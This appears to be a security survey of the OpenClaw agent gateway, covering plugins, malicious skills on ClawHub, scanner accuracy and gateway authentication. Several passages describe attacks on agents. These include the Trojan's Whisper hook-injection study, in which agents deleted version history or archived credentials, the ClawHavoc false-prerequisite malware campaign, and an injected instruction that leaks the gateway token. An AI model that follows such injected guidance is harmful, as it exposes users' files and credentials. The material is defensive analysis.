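If the invoice skill needs a program that is missing, its metadata can specify how to install it, for example through Homebrew or as a direct download. If the program is written in Go and Go isn't installed, the gateway first installs Go through Homebrew where it can. In May 2026, OpenClaw scanned these dependency installs and blocked critical findings unless the caller explicitly overrode the block. Suspicious findings produced only a warning.

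The operator may also give the skill an API key. OpenClaw adds the key to the environment of the host process when an agent run starts and restores the old environment afterwards. All code in a process can read its environment, so a plugin can read a key meant only for the invoice skill. Commands in the sandbox don't receive the key this way.

At the start of a session, OpenClaw puts the name, description and location of each eligible skill into the system prompt. The model opens the full `SKILL.md` only when it judges the skill relevant. The context therefore includes the author's description of every listed skill, even those the model never opens. A skill can opt out of this list and still be available to users as a slash command (a typed command such as `/invoice`). Some slash commands pass the user's text to a tool without going through the model.

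OpenClaw reuses the list of skills during a session, but by default it also watches the skill folders, so a change to `SKILL.md` can take effect on the agent's next turn. Connecting a Mac to a Linux gateway can also make Mac-only skills eligible mid-session, if the Mac accepts commands and has the necessary programs.

OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them. The agent is hard to restrict this way because its file tools can normally write to the workspace, which holds the highest-precedence skills. If the agent follows an injected instruction once, it could create a skill that influences later conversations. Turning off the watcher would only delay the skill's effect until the next session.

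### Why the exec policy can't check a suggestion

If the invoice skill includes an instruction to run `python3 make_invoice.py`, the model returns an ordinary tool call, and the exec policy applies to it as it would to any other command.

The policy can check the command because it is a definite request, with a program and arguments. The skill's suggestion is one of many sentences the model has read, and it may lead to different commands at different times, or to none. The tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it. A skill could also lead the model to recommend a weak firewall setting, which the user then applies by hand, so OpenClaw never receives a command.

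### How a plugin enters the gateway

OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry* describes the process as of October 2026. In outline:

1. OpenClaw looks for plugins in configured paths, workspace folders, global plugin folders and its own bundled set.
2. It reads each plugin's manifest, a file that describes the plugin and its settings.
3. It rejects plugins with unsafe file locations or permissions.
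4. It applies the operator's settings, including lists of allowed and denied plugins, to decide which ones to enable.
5. It loads the code of each enabled plugin and calls the plugin's `register` function.
6. It makes the registered features available to the rest of the gateway.

The manifest lets OpenClaw validate a plugin's settings without running its code. The code usually starts at step 5, though OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* notes that the gateway may load a trusted plugin's entry code earlier to determine what the plugin provides. Once loaded, a plugin can register tools for the model, messaging channels, web routes, background services and operations that clients call over the gateway connection. It can also register hooks, functions that run when a particular event occurs.

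Registration organises plugins but doesn't confine them. A plugin runs in the gateway's process, so its code can read the process's environment and start programs directly. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) recorded the maintainers' position that command execution by a plugin is part of the trusted plugin boundary. A plugin can run a command without a tool call from the model, so the command may never be checked against the exec policy.

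The command sandbox doesn't restrict plugins either, because the gateway runs outside it. Running the whole gateway in a container would limit a plugin's access to the host, but the plugin could still access the gateway's credentials.

OpenClaw also supports compatible bundles, which are packages it registers without importing their runtime code. A bundle is safer than a native plugin where it provides what the operator needs, but it can't replace a plugin that has to run code inside the gateway.

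Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has asked the operator to review the capabilities that a managed external plugin requests. The approval applies to the exact package reviewed, and OpenClaw asks again if an update requests more capabilities. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, an update awaiting review blocks the requested restart and leaves the previous plugin in place. Bundled plugins skip the review, and older plugins that were already enabled keep their access.

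The review helps the operator notice a plugin that requests more than its purpose requires. It is less useful against a dishonest plugin, because native code in the gateway process can do things its author never declared. OpenClaw leaves the safety of the code to code review and checks on where the package came from.

Plugins change less readily than skills during a session. In May 2026, OpenClaw told operators to restart the gateway after changing a plugin. By October, a refresh operation could load new plugin code without a restart. Edits to a plugin's source files still don't affect the running copy until the next reload. OpenClaw also rejects plugins from different workspaces that use the same identifier, but lets one skill replace another with the same name.

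### Flaws in the installation path

Installing an extension involves handling files from someone the operator may not trust, before anyone has decided to run them. OpenClaw's fixes address several of the resulting risks.

A package can contain a symbolic link that leads outside its own folder. Before OpenClaw accepts a skill from a workspace or an extra folder, it resolves such links and requires both the skill folder and its `SKILL.md` to be inside the configured location. It also blocks a plugin whose entry file resolves to a path outside the plugin's folder.

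OpenClaw also checks plugin permissions. It blocks a plugin if every account on the machine can write to its folder, because another user could replace the code. Plugins that don't come with OpenClaw must also belong to the gateway's account or to the administrator. For bundled plugins, OpenClaw skips the ownership check and tries to repair open permissions, since some package installers create folders that anyone can modify.

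A hard link is a second name for a file, so following links doesn't reveal it. A file outside the package can therefore appear to be an ordinary part of it. Version 2026.8.1 rejects hard links among the files that external plugins expose to the gateway.

**Unsafe hook loading.** Loading a hook also runs its code with the gateway's authority. If OpenClaw has an older way of loading hooks alongside the current one, both need the same checks. Version 2026.8.1 stopped loading inline hook modules, a retired format, so they no longer need separate checks. The same release tightened isolation and approval checks for plugin hooks.

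**Dependency scripts.** OpenClaw uses npm, the package manager for JavaScript, to install many plugins and hooks. An npm package can include scripts that run during installation, before the operator has enabled the plugin or hook. An OpenClaw code change, *fix(security): harden plugin/hook npm installs*, restricted npm-based installs to packages from the registry and told npm to ignore scripts while preparing those packages.

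Even with scripts disabled, npm could run a program chosen by an attacker, according to the advisory *GHSA m3mh 3mpg 37hw*. OpenClaw ran npm inside a local package's folder, where npm applied a settings file supplied by the package. Those settings, combined with a dependency fetched through Git, could cause npm to run the attacker's program.

An enabled malicious plugin could run its code anyway, but this flaw let the attacker run code during installation, before an operator who may have planned to inspect the plugin before enabling it could do so. By May 2026, OpenClaw treated local folders and archives as complete packages and no longer ran `npm install` for them, which removed the step this attack needed. It still installs dependencies for plugins from npm or Git, but only when the operator explicitly installs or updates them.

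Version 2026.8.1 also requires a full commit identifier for skills that ClawHub installs from GitHub, because a branch or tag can later point to different code. OpenClaw now also stops if a download of the installer script for Homebrew or NodeSource (a supplier of Node.js packages) fails, redirects or doesn't look like a script. This check catches broken downloads but would let a malicious script through.

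### Trojan's Whisper

An extension can also cause harm even if the installer has no flaws. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious skills that use a start-up hook to add guidance to the agent's context before the user's first message. The guidance described harmful actions as routine good practice. When the user later made a vague request, the agent could treat one of those actions as part of the task.

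Legitimate skills use hooks too. Liu and colleagues found hooks of this general kind in 134 popular skills on ClawHub, one of which had 221,000 downloads.

The researchers built 26 malicious skills and tested each with two requests on six models, 312 runs in all. Ten skills were meant to make the agent carry out harmful actions, eight to make it give unsafe advice, and eight to insert unwanted content such as advertising. The agent ran on OpenClaw 2026.3.12 with default settings and had full access to a simulated developer's files, which included fake credentials.

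The reported success rates ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%. In one example, a user asked the agent to free disk space and it deleted the folders containing the projects' version history. In another, a user asked for help moving to a new machine, and the agent collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and project secrets into a single archive.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Most vulnerable, with high success rates in five of six attack categories |
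| Kimi K2.5 | Second most vulnerable, especially to information gathering and data leaks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Vulnerable to lasting system changes and data leaks |
| Qwen3 Max | Some successes scattered across categories |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Successes only with recommendations of malicious packages |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most resistant overall, but vulnerable to data leaks and malicious package recommendations |

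A success could be anything from stealing credentials to adding an advertisement, so 64.2% isn't the rate of serious damage. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 78 prompts and success rates up to 89%, but 312 runs on six models is consistent with 52 prompts. Neither 16.0% nor 64.2% is a whole number of successes out of 52, so both may be averages across categories.

The comparison without malicious guidance is weaker still. Liu and colleagues ran it only on DeepSeek-V3, which was not one of the six models in the main test. Its rates were zero in three categories, but 0.12 for disruption, 0.22 for data leaks and 0.5 for lasting system changes. If these are proportions, the model made lasting system changes half the time without any attack. For the six models in the main test, it is unclear how much of the measured behaviour the guidance caused.

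The assumed attacker controls a skill's hooks but can't run code on the machine without the agent's cooperation. These conditions are hard to reconcile, because a hook is itself code, and an attacker whose hook already runs in the gateway could steal the files directly. OpenClaw's April description of the skill format also has no field for hooks. The experiment is more useful as evidence of what misleading text can achieve once it is in the context.

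The agent's commands ran without approval prompts under the default exec policy. Even with prompts, a person who had just asked for a clean-up might well have approved a clean-up command. A sandbox without access to the home folder would have protected the SSH keys more reliably than approval prompts, but Liu and colleagues did not assume one.

Liu and colleagues also suggest giving the model only structured information about an extension, such as tool names and permitted actions, instead of free text. This would block the attack at its source, but they acknowledge that extensions would become less flexible. Skills would be especially limited, because written instructions are most of what they provide.

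### Declared permissions in other systems

AlexClaw, another agent system, enforces declared permissions while an extension runs. Its dynamic skills are code modules, so they resemble OpenClaw's plugins more than its skills. According to AlexClaw's *Dynamic Skill Sandbox*, a skill that declares only web reading and model calls can't store anything in memory. Each run gets a signed token containing only the declared permissions, and this set can't grow when one skill calls another. This is stronger than OpenClaw's review at installation, provided that skills can't bypass the permission check.

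Plugins for Samuel, a tool with installable plugins, can request more specific permissions, such as writing to one folder, contacting one website or running one program. Samuel automatically grants capabilities it considers safe, such as reading the workspace, and lists the risky ones for approval. The operator has to accept all the risky ones or abandon the installation, so they cannot install a plugin but refuse it the network access it requests. An option for unattended installs accepts the risky ones without prompting the operator.

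An extension can also run in a separate process. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an extension run as a server that the agent contacts with structured requests. When that server is a separate process, its code doesn't share the gateway's memory, and the operator can run it under a restricted account. But if it runs under the operator's own account without a sandbox, it can still read the operator's files.

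Declared permissions and separate processes limit what an extension's own code can do. But in *Trojan's Whisper*, the extension only had to add text to the context, and the agent then carried out the harmful actions with its own permissions. A permission system could treat adding start-up guidance as a risky capability that needs the operator's approval, but the operator would still have to read the guidance and judge whether it was misleading.

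## Malicious skills, and how registries try to stop them

In early February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub. The registry required neither a signature nor a security review, according to the software security company Snyk (2026).

That month Koi (2026), another security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Koi sells monitoring of such marketplaces and used its report to promote a scanner, so it has an interest in alarming figures. But it published the names of the original 341 skills and gave ClawHub the list, which makes its finding easier to check.

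The ClawHavoc skills offered things people were likely to look for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's command-line program. Later additions included fake security scanners.

### The false prerequisite

Koi's list includes 24 skills named after Yahoo Finance, each with a different random suffix. Koi reports nearly identical tactics across the campaign, and on that pattern an attack through one of these skills would go as follows:

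1. The operator wants share prices, and installs a Yahoo Finance skill or lets the agent install it.
2. The skill's documentation looks professional, but a section headed "Prerequisites" claims that the skill needs a helper program.
3. On Windows, the instructions link to a password-protected archive. On a Mac, they link to a page with a script to paste into the terminal.
4. The operator runs the installer, which installs malware that steals passwords and other credentials.

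A malicious skill may contain only text and links, one of which leads to a password-protected archive holding the harmful program. A scanner that examines the skill's files won't find the program, and even if it follows the link, the password keeps it from looking inside the archive.

Snyk (2026) describes how the same trick, used in a fake Google skill, looks to the user. The agent reads the skill, reports that a helper program is missing and passes on the link. The request seems ordinary because many legitimate skills need extra programs, and it comes from an assistant the user already relies on.

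The exec policy and any sandbox apply if the agent runs the installer, but not if the operator pastes the script into their own terminal.

Some malicious skills carry their own harmful code. Koi found two that offered a working search of a betting market but had a backdoor, hidden among hundreds of ordinary lines of code, that opened whenever someone searched. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which often contains credentials, to an outside address.

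### Later cases

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a fake ClawHub program with 7,743 downloads. Snyk identified it on 2 February, and ClawHub removed it the next day. Later that day, Snyk found a renamed version on the registry. The download figure doesn't show how many people ran the installer.

Registries other than ClawHub also hosted malicious skills. In March, *MalSkills* (2026) reported a scan of about 150,000 skills. Two researchers confirmed that 400 of them, spread over seven registries, were malicious. Three of those registries claimed to have security checks, and 262 of the malicious skills there had not been publicly reported before.

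*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 703 malicious skills collected from public registries and sharing sites by June. Of these, 86.3% used a false prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%. A small number attacked the agent itself, for example by trying to change its identity or which instructions it prioritizes.

Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection in their collection, whereas Snyk reported it in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills. Much of this difference probably comes from definitions. Snyk's scanner labels a deceptive installation step as prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues classify most such cases by the fake program being installed.

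### How many skills are malicious

Published counts range from well under 1% of skills to more than a third, largely because they count different things. In its *ToxicSkills* audit of 5 February, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them, but some of these flaws were honest mistakes, such as an API key the author forgot to remove. Human reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76. Snyk's headline nevertheless refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", about 19 times the number confirmed.

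The academic study *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, counting only skills whose harmful behaviour was verified and excluding flaws caused by negligence. It confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the 157 in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and could establish malicious intent in only 95.

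The same team removed duplicates from the 703 skills Guo and colleagues had collected, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. If duplicates are counted, an attacker can add 50 to the total by uploading one skill under 50 names.

ClawHub's own figures come from *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA. The figures are the registry's automated verdicts, and Koc and colleagues explicitly don't offer them as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

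| Source | Sample | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious skills | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | Over 10,700 on ClawHub, 16 February | Malicious skills | 824 | About 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh, 5 February | Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk | Same | At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | Same | Malicious, confirmed by people | 76 | 1.9% |
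| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 in public registries, February | Malicious, behaviour verified | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries, March | Malicious, confirmed by people | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May | Automated "malicious" verdict | 206 | 0.3% |

The share of ClawHub skills classed as malicious fell from 11.9% to 0.3% as the registry grew more than twentyfold, its staff removed skills that researchers reported, and the definition of "malicious" changed. The fall therefore doesn't show that attackers lost interest. ClawHub's "malicious" verdict can cover a skill that doesn't harm the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues give the example of a browser tool that promoted ways around websites' bot detection.

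Secondary reports add further errors. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites over 800 ClawHavoc skills as roughly 20% of ClawHub, but the share is about 8% by Koi's own numbers. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, repeats a finding by the antivirus company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. That figure covers only the registry's first few weeks.

### What each kind of scanner can detect

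A code scanner compares a skill's files with rules for suspicious patterns, such as reading a credential and then contacting the network. It is fast, and it can find a hidden backdoor if someone has written a rule for it. Yang and colleagues describe a weather skill that added an attacker's login key to the machine. One scanner had a rule for this, but another didn't. Rules work poorly on instructions written in ordinary language, because a skill's author can ask for the same action in many ways.

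Malware databases recognise files and addresses that someone has already reported. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. Guo and colleagues found that the share of malicious skills VirusTotal caught varied by 66 percentage points depending on the test set. As one would expect, it ranked at the top on skills collected from registries, most of which were copies from a few campaigns, and near the bottom on the full benchmark, which is mainly newly generated attacks.

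A reviewing model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, so it is the best suited of the three to detect a false prerequisite, but it can still make the wrong decision. Yang and colleagues studied 177 misses by skill-vetter, a set of review instructions for a coding agent. In 92 of them, the reviewer recognised the harmful instructions but let the skill through because its files contained no executable code. Skills with false prerequisites are designed to look like this, with harmful instructions but no executable code. When a model in another scanner reviewed one of the ClawHavoc YouTube skills, it treated the fake helper program as a normal installation step.

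Some scanners skip text beyond a size limit, so an attacker could hide an instruction past that limit in a long file. Researchers have also built attacks that split harmful behaviour across several skills, each of which looks harmless when scanned alone.

ClawHub combines these methods. As of May 2026, it checked skills with a code scanner, with VirusTotal and with SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool for finding risky instructions and excessive permissions. A model then used the results and information about the skill's source to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. By the time of Yang and colleagues' study, the registry also used AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's model-based scanner.

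Koc and colleagues found that the three scanners rarely agreed. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. They argue that each tool examines a different kind of risk, so a registry needs all of them. That is partly right, since an antivirus engine can't detect a misleading sentence. But scanners that make many random mistakes would also disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the tools complement each other.

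*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) checked ClawHub's scanner results against human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the results and decided which ones needed review, a broader category than malicious. The model-based scanner flagged 61% of those skills, VirusTotal 25% and the code scanner 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers judged that about 24% needed review. The sample came from a small pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March, so it may not represent the whole registry.

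### Independent tests on malicious skills

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more strictly whether detection carries over to unfamiliar collections. They trained a simple text classifier on some collections and tested it on others, alongside three existing scanners.

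| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's code scanner | Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | Yang and colleagues | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | Yang and colleagues | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | Yang and colleagues | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% |
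| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's scanner, run locally | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Trained text classifier | Wang and colleagues | 95.6% | 62.4% |

SkillSpector's rules caught 52.0% of malicious skills in one test and none in the other. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts, which puts a rule-based code scanner at a disadvantage. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how SkillSpector performs on ClawHub, where it uses a model and receives more of the skill.

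The classifier's result shows more clearly why detectors should be tested on unfamiliar collections. It flagged only 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test data were a random split of the same collections, but 62.4% when the test collections were unfamiliar. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice.

Even skill-vetter, the best performer overall in the study by Yang and colleagues, did much worse when they tested it on 154 malicious skills from a benchmark they had not used before. It missed about 109 with the model that had caught 93.0% in the main test, and about 52 with GPT-5.4. Revised instructions for the reviewer reduced the misses with GPT-5.4 to about 32, but made the results slightly worse with the original model. No registry in the study used skill-vetter, so its figures don't describe the protection that ClawHub's users receive.

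Snyk claims that its critical-level detectors catch 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and flag none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Snyk developed its detection policies from malicious skills it had already encountered, so this isn't a held-out test. Popular skills are also probably easier to clear than obscure ones.

### When malicious skills are rare

A scanner's false alarms matter more when few skills are malicious. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, s the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills it flags. The share of flagged skills that are malicious is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

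The table uses a hypothetical set of 10,000 skills and is not an estimate for any registry. It uses skill-vetter's better result, so s is 93.0% and f is 6.3%. The two values for p are close to ClawHub's automated verdicts in May and to Koi's count in mid-February.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills | Caught | Missed | Harmless skills flagged | Flagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
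| 0.3% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 628 | 4% |
| 8% | 800 | 744 | 56 | 580 | 56% |

At the lower share, about 22 harmless skills are flagged for every malicious one. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would mostly block skills from honest authors. If it only showed a warning, users would soon learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

ClawHub's code scanner avoids this problem by flagging very little, so it would catch only about two of the 30 malicious skills. It raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%, which in this example would mean about 50 harmless skills flagged.

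*MalSkills* shows that a scanner can do better on a real registry. It flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and the researchers confirmed that 400 of them (65%) were malicious. They checked only the flagged skills, so the number of malicious skills the scanner missed is unknown.

Fewer false alarms would help more than a slightly higher catch rate. Yang and colleagues traced 36% of the findings behind false alarms to skills accessing credentials or local files, often for good reason. One scanner blocked a telephone service's skill for sending an API key to the company that had issued it. Many useful skills need credentials, so a scanner has to check where a skill sends them.

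### ClawHub's moderation record

In spring 2026, OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them were rescan appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly labeled "suspicious".

These figures show that false alarms took up much of the moderators' time. They don't give a false-alarm rate, because OpenClaw didn't say how many skills had the label or how many authors never appealed. At the end of May, ClawHub rated 25,504 skills as suspicious, or 37.8% of the total. Koc and colleagues describe the label as advice to review a skill before trusting it, but the skill's author may reasonably see it as an accusation.

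A rescan can also change the result by chance. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times on the same skills. On a collection of particularly difficult cases, SkillSpector gave different verdicts across runs for 57.4% of skills and AI-Infra-Guard for 64.3%. The researchers used a small model, and ClawHub's setup may be more consistent. If it isn't, an honest author or an attacker might clear a skill just by requesting another scan. Moderators should therefore look at the evidence behind an appeal, not only at whether the latest scan cleared the skill.

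Users do little to help find bad skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.9% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment.

### Identity, signatures and versions

Checking a publisher's identity makes mass uploading harder. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from registries and sharing sites, so closing those accounts early would have stopped most of them. But an attacker can open new accounts or steal an established one, and a known author can still make mistakes. ClawHub labelled a known OpenClaw maintainer's skill as suspicious because it could receive commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

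A digital signature lets a user check that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. An attacker can sign malware too, so a signature doesn't show that the files are safe. It identifies the publisher only if someone has tied the key to a person or company. Koi found that the Mac malware in ClawHavoc carried a signature with a random identifier and no Apple developer certificate, so the signature didn't identify the publisher. In June 2026, signing on ClawHub was still a proposal.

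Pinning a version means installing one exact copy of a skill and keeping it until the operator chooses another. This prevents a harmless skill from turning malicious through an update, but it also delays security fixes. Pinning doesn't control what the skill downloads later. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the skills it confirmed as malicious, fetched and ran outside content while in use. The author of such a skill can change what it does without publishing a new version.

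Registries therefore need to scan each new version and rescan old ones as malware databases grow, because rescanning can find attacks that nobody recognised at publication. The cost depends mostly on the model. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, reviewing 65,000 skills with skill-vetter would cost about $75 using Qwen3.6 and about $33,000 using GPT-5.4. The cheaper model also had the better overall result in their main test, so cost is a poor reason not to rescan.

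### Permissions and removal

A declared permission list lets a scanner or a user compare what a skill claims to need with what it does. A weather skill that reads the agent's configuration file would stand out. ClawHub skills declare little that can be compared this way. Xiong and Zhang looked for signs that skills use shell commands, credentials and other sensitive capabilities, and found fewer than 0.3% of those signs in declared fields and the rest in the skills' ordinary text.

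Few skill authors declare permissions, so a missing declaration is weak evidence of malice, although some scanners treat it as a warning. The runtime also has to enforce permissions while the skill runs, as AlexClaw does for its code modules. Even enforced permissions can't stop an operator from following instructions for a false prerequisite outside the agent.

Removing a skill from the registry prevents new installations, but copies already on people's machines remain. Snyk recommends that an operator who has installed a malicious skill delete it, replace any credentials it could have reached, and check the agent's memory files for instructions it may have left behind. If the operator also ran a fake helper program, deleting the skill won't remove that program, and the whole machine needs checking.

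## How the gateway authenticates and authorises open connections

A malicious skill can copy the gateway's access token before anyone deletes the skill. Whoever has the token can then try to connect to the gateway without going through the model. How much they can do depends on what the gateway checks when a client connects and what it checks again afterwards.

### Why the connection stays open

An ordinary web exchange ends once the server responds to the client's request. Each request includes a credential, which the server can check every time.

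A WebSocket connection begins as a web request and stays open. OpenClaw's gateway needs an open connection because it often has to send messages, such as the next words of a reply, an approval prompt or a command for a node, without first receiving a request. A Mac behind a home router usually can't accept connections from outside, but it can open one to the gateway and wait for commands.

The client presents its credential only once, when it opens the connection. The connection may last for days, and the operator may change the client's permissions during that time. The gateway therefore has to store the permissions it granted, check every later message against them, and update them when the operator makes a change.

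Connections also break often, for example when a laptop goes to sleep. In an earlier 2026 version of the protocol, OpenClaw had clients retry after one second, then wait longer between attempts, up to 30 seconds. The client stores a credential so that it can reconnect without the user having to approve the laptop each time it wakes, but an attacker can copy that credential.

### From handshake to command

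Suppose the operator uses a command-line client on a laptop to run the disk-space check on the Mac. Based on OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* and the earlier edition, the sequence is roughly:

1. The gateway sends the laptop a challenge containing the time and a nonce, a value it uses only once.
2. The laptop replies with a connection request. This contains its credential, the role and scopes it wants, and its public key. The laptop signs these details and the nonce with the matching private key.
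3. The gateway checks the credential and the signature. It also checks that the device's identifier matches the public key and that the timestamp is recent.
4. The gateway looks up the device's pairing record, which lists the roles and scopes the operator has approved. A new device normally has to wait for approval.
5. The gateway replies with the role and scopes that apply to this connection. A newly paired device usually also receives a device token for later connections.
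6. The laptop requests the disk-space check. The gateway works out which scope the request needs and refuses it if the connection lacks that scope.
7. The gateway checks which commands it allows nodes to receive, then forwards this one. The Mac applies its own exec policy before running it.

Because the signature covers a fresh nonce, someone who records a handshake can't replay it later. The signature shows that the client has the device's private key, but not who is using the device.

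The Mac connected earlier through the same handshake, but with the role of node instead of operator, and listed the commands it could execute. The gateway treats such a list as a claim and checks it against its own allowlist. According to OpenClaw, since version 2026.3.31 the gateway has also held back a new node's commands until someone approves the pairing.

OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten scopes for operator connections. These matter most here:

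| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Reading status, logs and sessions |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages, using tools and relaying ordinary commands to nodes, plus everything in `operator.read` |
| `operator.sessions.read` | Reading the sessions visible to this person |
| `operator.sessions.write` | Starting and continuing this person's own sessions |
| `operator.approvals` | Answering approval requests |
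| `operator.pairing` | Managing paired devices and nodes |
| `operator.admin` | Everything, including changes to the configuration |

The required scope can depend on the details of a request. Listing folders on the gateway machine requires `operator.write`, and the gateway limits callers without admin scope to agent workspaces. Listing folders on a node requires `operator.admin`. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the gateway refuses any method that has no assigned scope, so forgetting to classify a new method makes it unusable but doesn't create a security hole.

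The gateway also applies scopes to what it sends. It sends conversation updates only to connections with `operator.read` or the narrower `operator.sessions.read`, which covers only conversations visible to the connected person. Without this check, a client allowed only to manage pairing might still receive private conversations.

A client with `operator.write` can send the agent a message asking it to run a command, and under the default exec policy the command runs without an approval prompt. Withholding `operator.admin` from a client therefore does little to protect a machine that uses the default policy.

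### Who may approve a device

A caller who approves a new operator device can't give it more authority than they have. A caller with `operator.pairing` and `operator.read` can approve a device that requests read access, but not one that requests write access. Approving any device in the node role requires `operator.admin`.

OpenClaw requires separate approval for the commands a node offers. To approve a node without commands, the approver needs only `operator.pairing`. Ordinary commands also require `operator.write`, and a node that can run shell commands or relay a browser requires `operator.admin`. The requirements can be looser after approval. For example, each action that controls a node's screen and keyboard requires write scope, not admin scope. Because the strict check happens when the node joins, the operator should read the command list carefully then.

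The automatic approval for direct loopback connections is an exception to this process. A connection from the same machine through its local network address doesn't qualify, and neither does a loopback request with headers showing that a proxy forwarded it. The exception makes local programs convenient to use, but Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* points out that a script on a web page also connects from the local machine.

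Pairing a phone with a setup code now gives the phone an operator token as well as a node token. In the earlier edition, it received only the node token. The operator token can't change pairings or use admin methods, but it can read the secrets in OpenClaw's voice settings. A lost phone could therefore expose those secrets as well as its camera and location.

### What each credential proves

The gateway requires authentication by default, even on loopback. In May 2026, OpenClaw's setup process generated a token for this. Operators can choose between several authentication modes, and paired devices have their own tokens.

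| Credential | What it proves | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token | The client has the gateway's common secret | Act as a full operator through the gateway's web endpoints |
| Shared password | Same | Same |
| Trusted proxy identity | A proxy the gateway trusts has identified this person | Use that person's permissions |
| Device token | The gateway issued this token to an approved device for one role | Use the device's approved scopes, normally only with its private key as well |

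The shared token and password offer the least control over what a caller can do. On the web endpoints, the gateway grants a caller using either one the full default set of operator scopes, even if the caller asks for fewer. On a WebSocket connection, a new device using either one normally still has to pair. An operator who wants a read-only status display should pair it as a device with `operator.read`, because the shared token would give it much more access.

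With a trusted proxy, people log in to a separate program that forwards their requests and adds their identity in a header. This lets the gateway tell people apart, but only if nobody can bypass the proxy or forge its headers. In May 2026, OpenClaw refused by default to trust proxies on the gateway's own machine, because any local program could write the same headers. OpenClaw can also accept identities from Tailscale, a private networking service, after checking them with the Tailscale program on the gateway's machine. OpenClaw's maintainers advise against this if hostile programs may run on that machine.

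A device token limits the damage better because it belongs to one device and one role, and the operator can revoke it without affecting other clients. Using the token also requires the device's private key, which helps if the token leaks through a log. This requirement helps less against malware on the laptop, which can probably copy both.

Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed an attack that uses a stolen shared token. One of the agent's tools accepted a gateway address as a parameter, so an injected instruction could direct it to an attacker's server. OpenClaw sent its token to that server during the handshake. With the token, an attacker who could reach the real gateway could connect as an operator and rewrite a node's list of approved programs. The next command could run any program the attacker had added.

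OpenClaw fixed both parts. The tool now accepts only loopback addresses and the remote gateway in the operator's configuration, and the general route for node commands no longer accepts changes to approvals. The first fix matters more, because the second alone would leave a stolen operator token useful for many other things.

### Why authority must come from the session

The connection request includes the role and scopes that the client wants, and an attacker can put anything in those fields. The gateway therefore has to grant only what its own records support. The same applies to later messages. If the gateway accepted a field claiming that the sender is the owner, any client could give itself owner access, including a display with read access.

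CVE-2026-44118 arose because OpenClaw's gateway determined a client's authority from a field the client supplied. The fix takes that authority from the authenticated session, so a false claim in the field no longer affects the client's authority.

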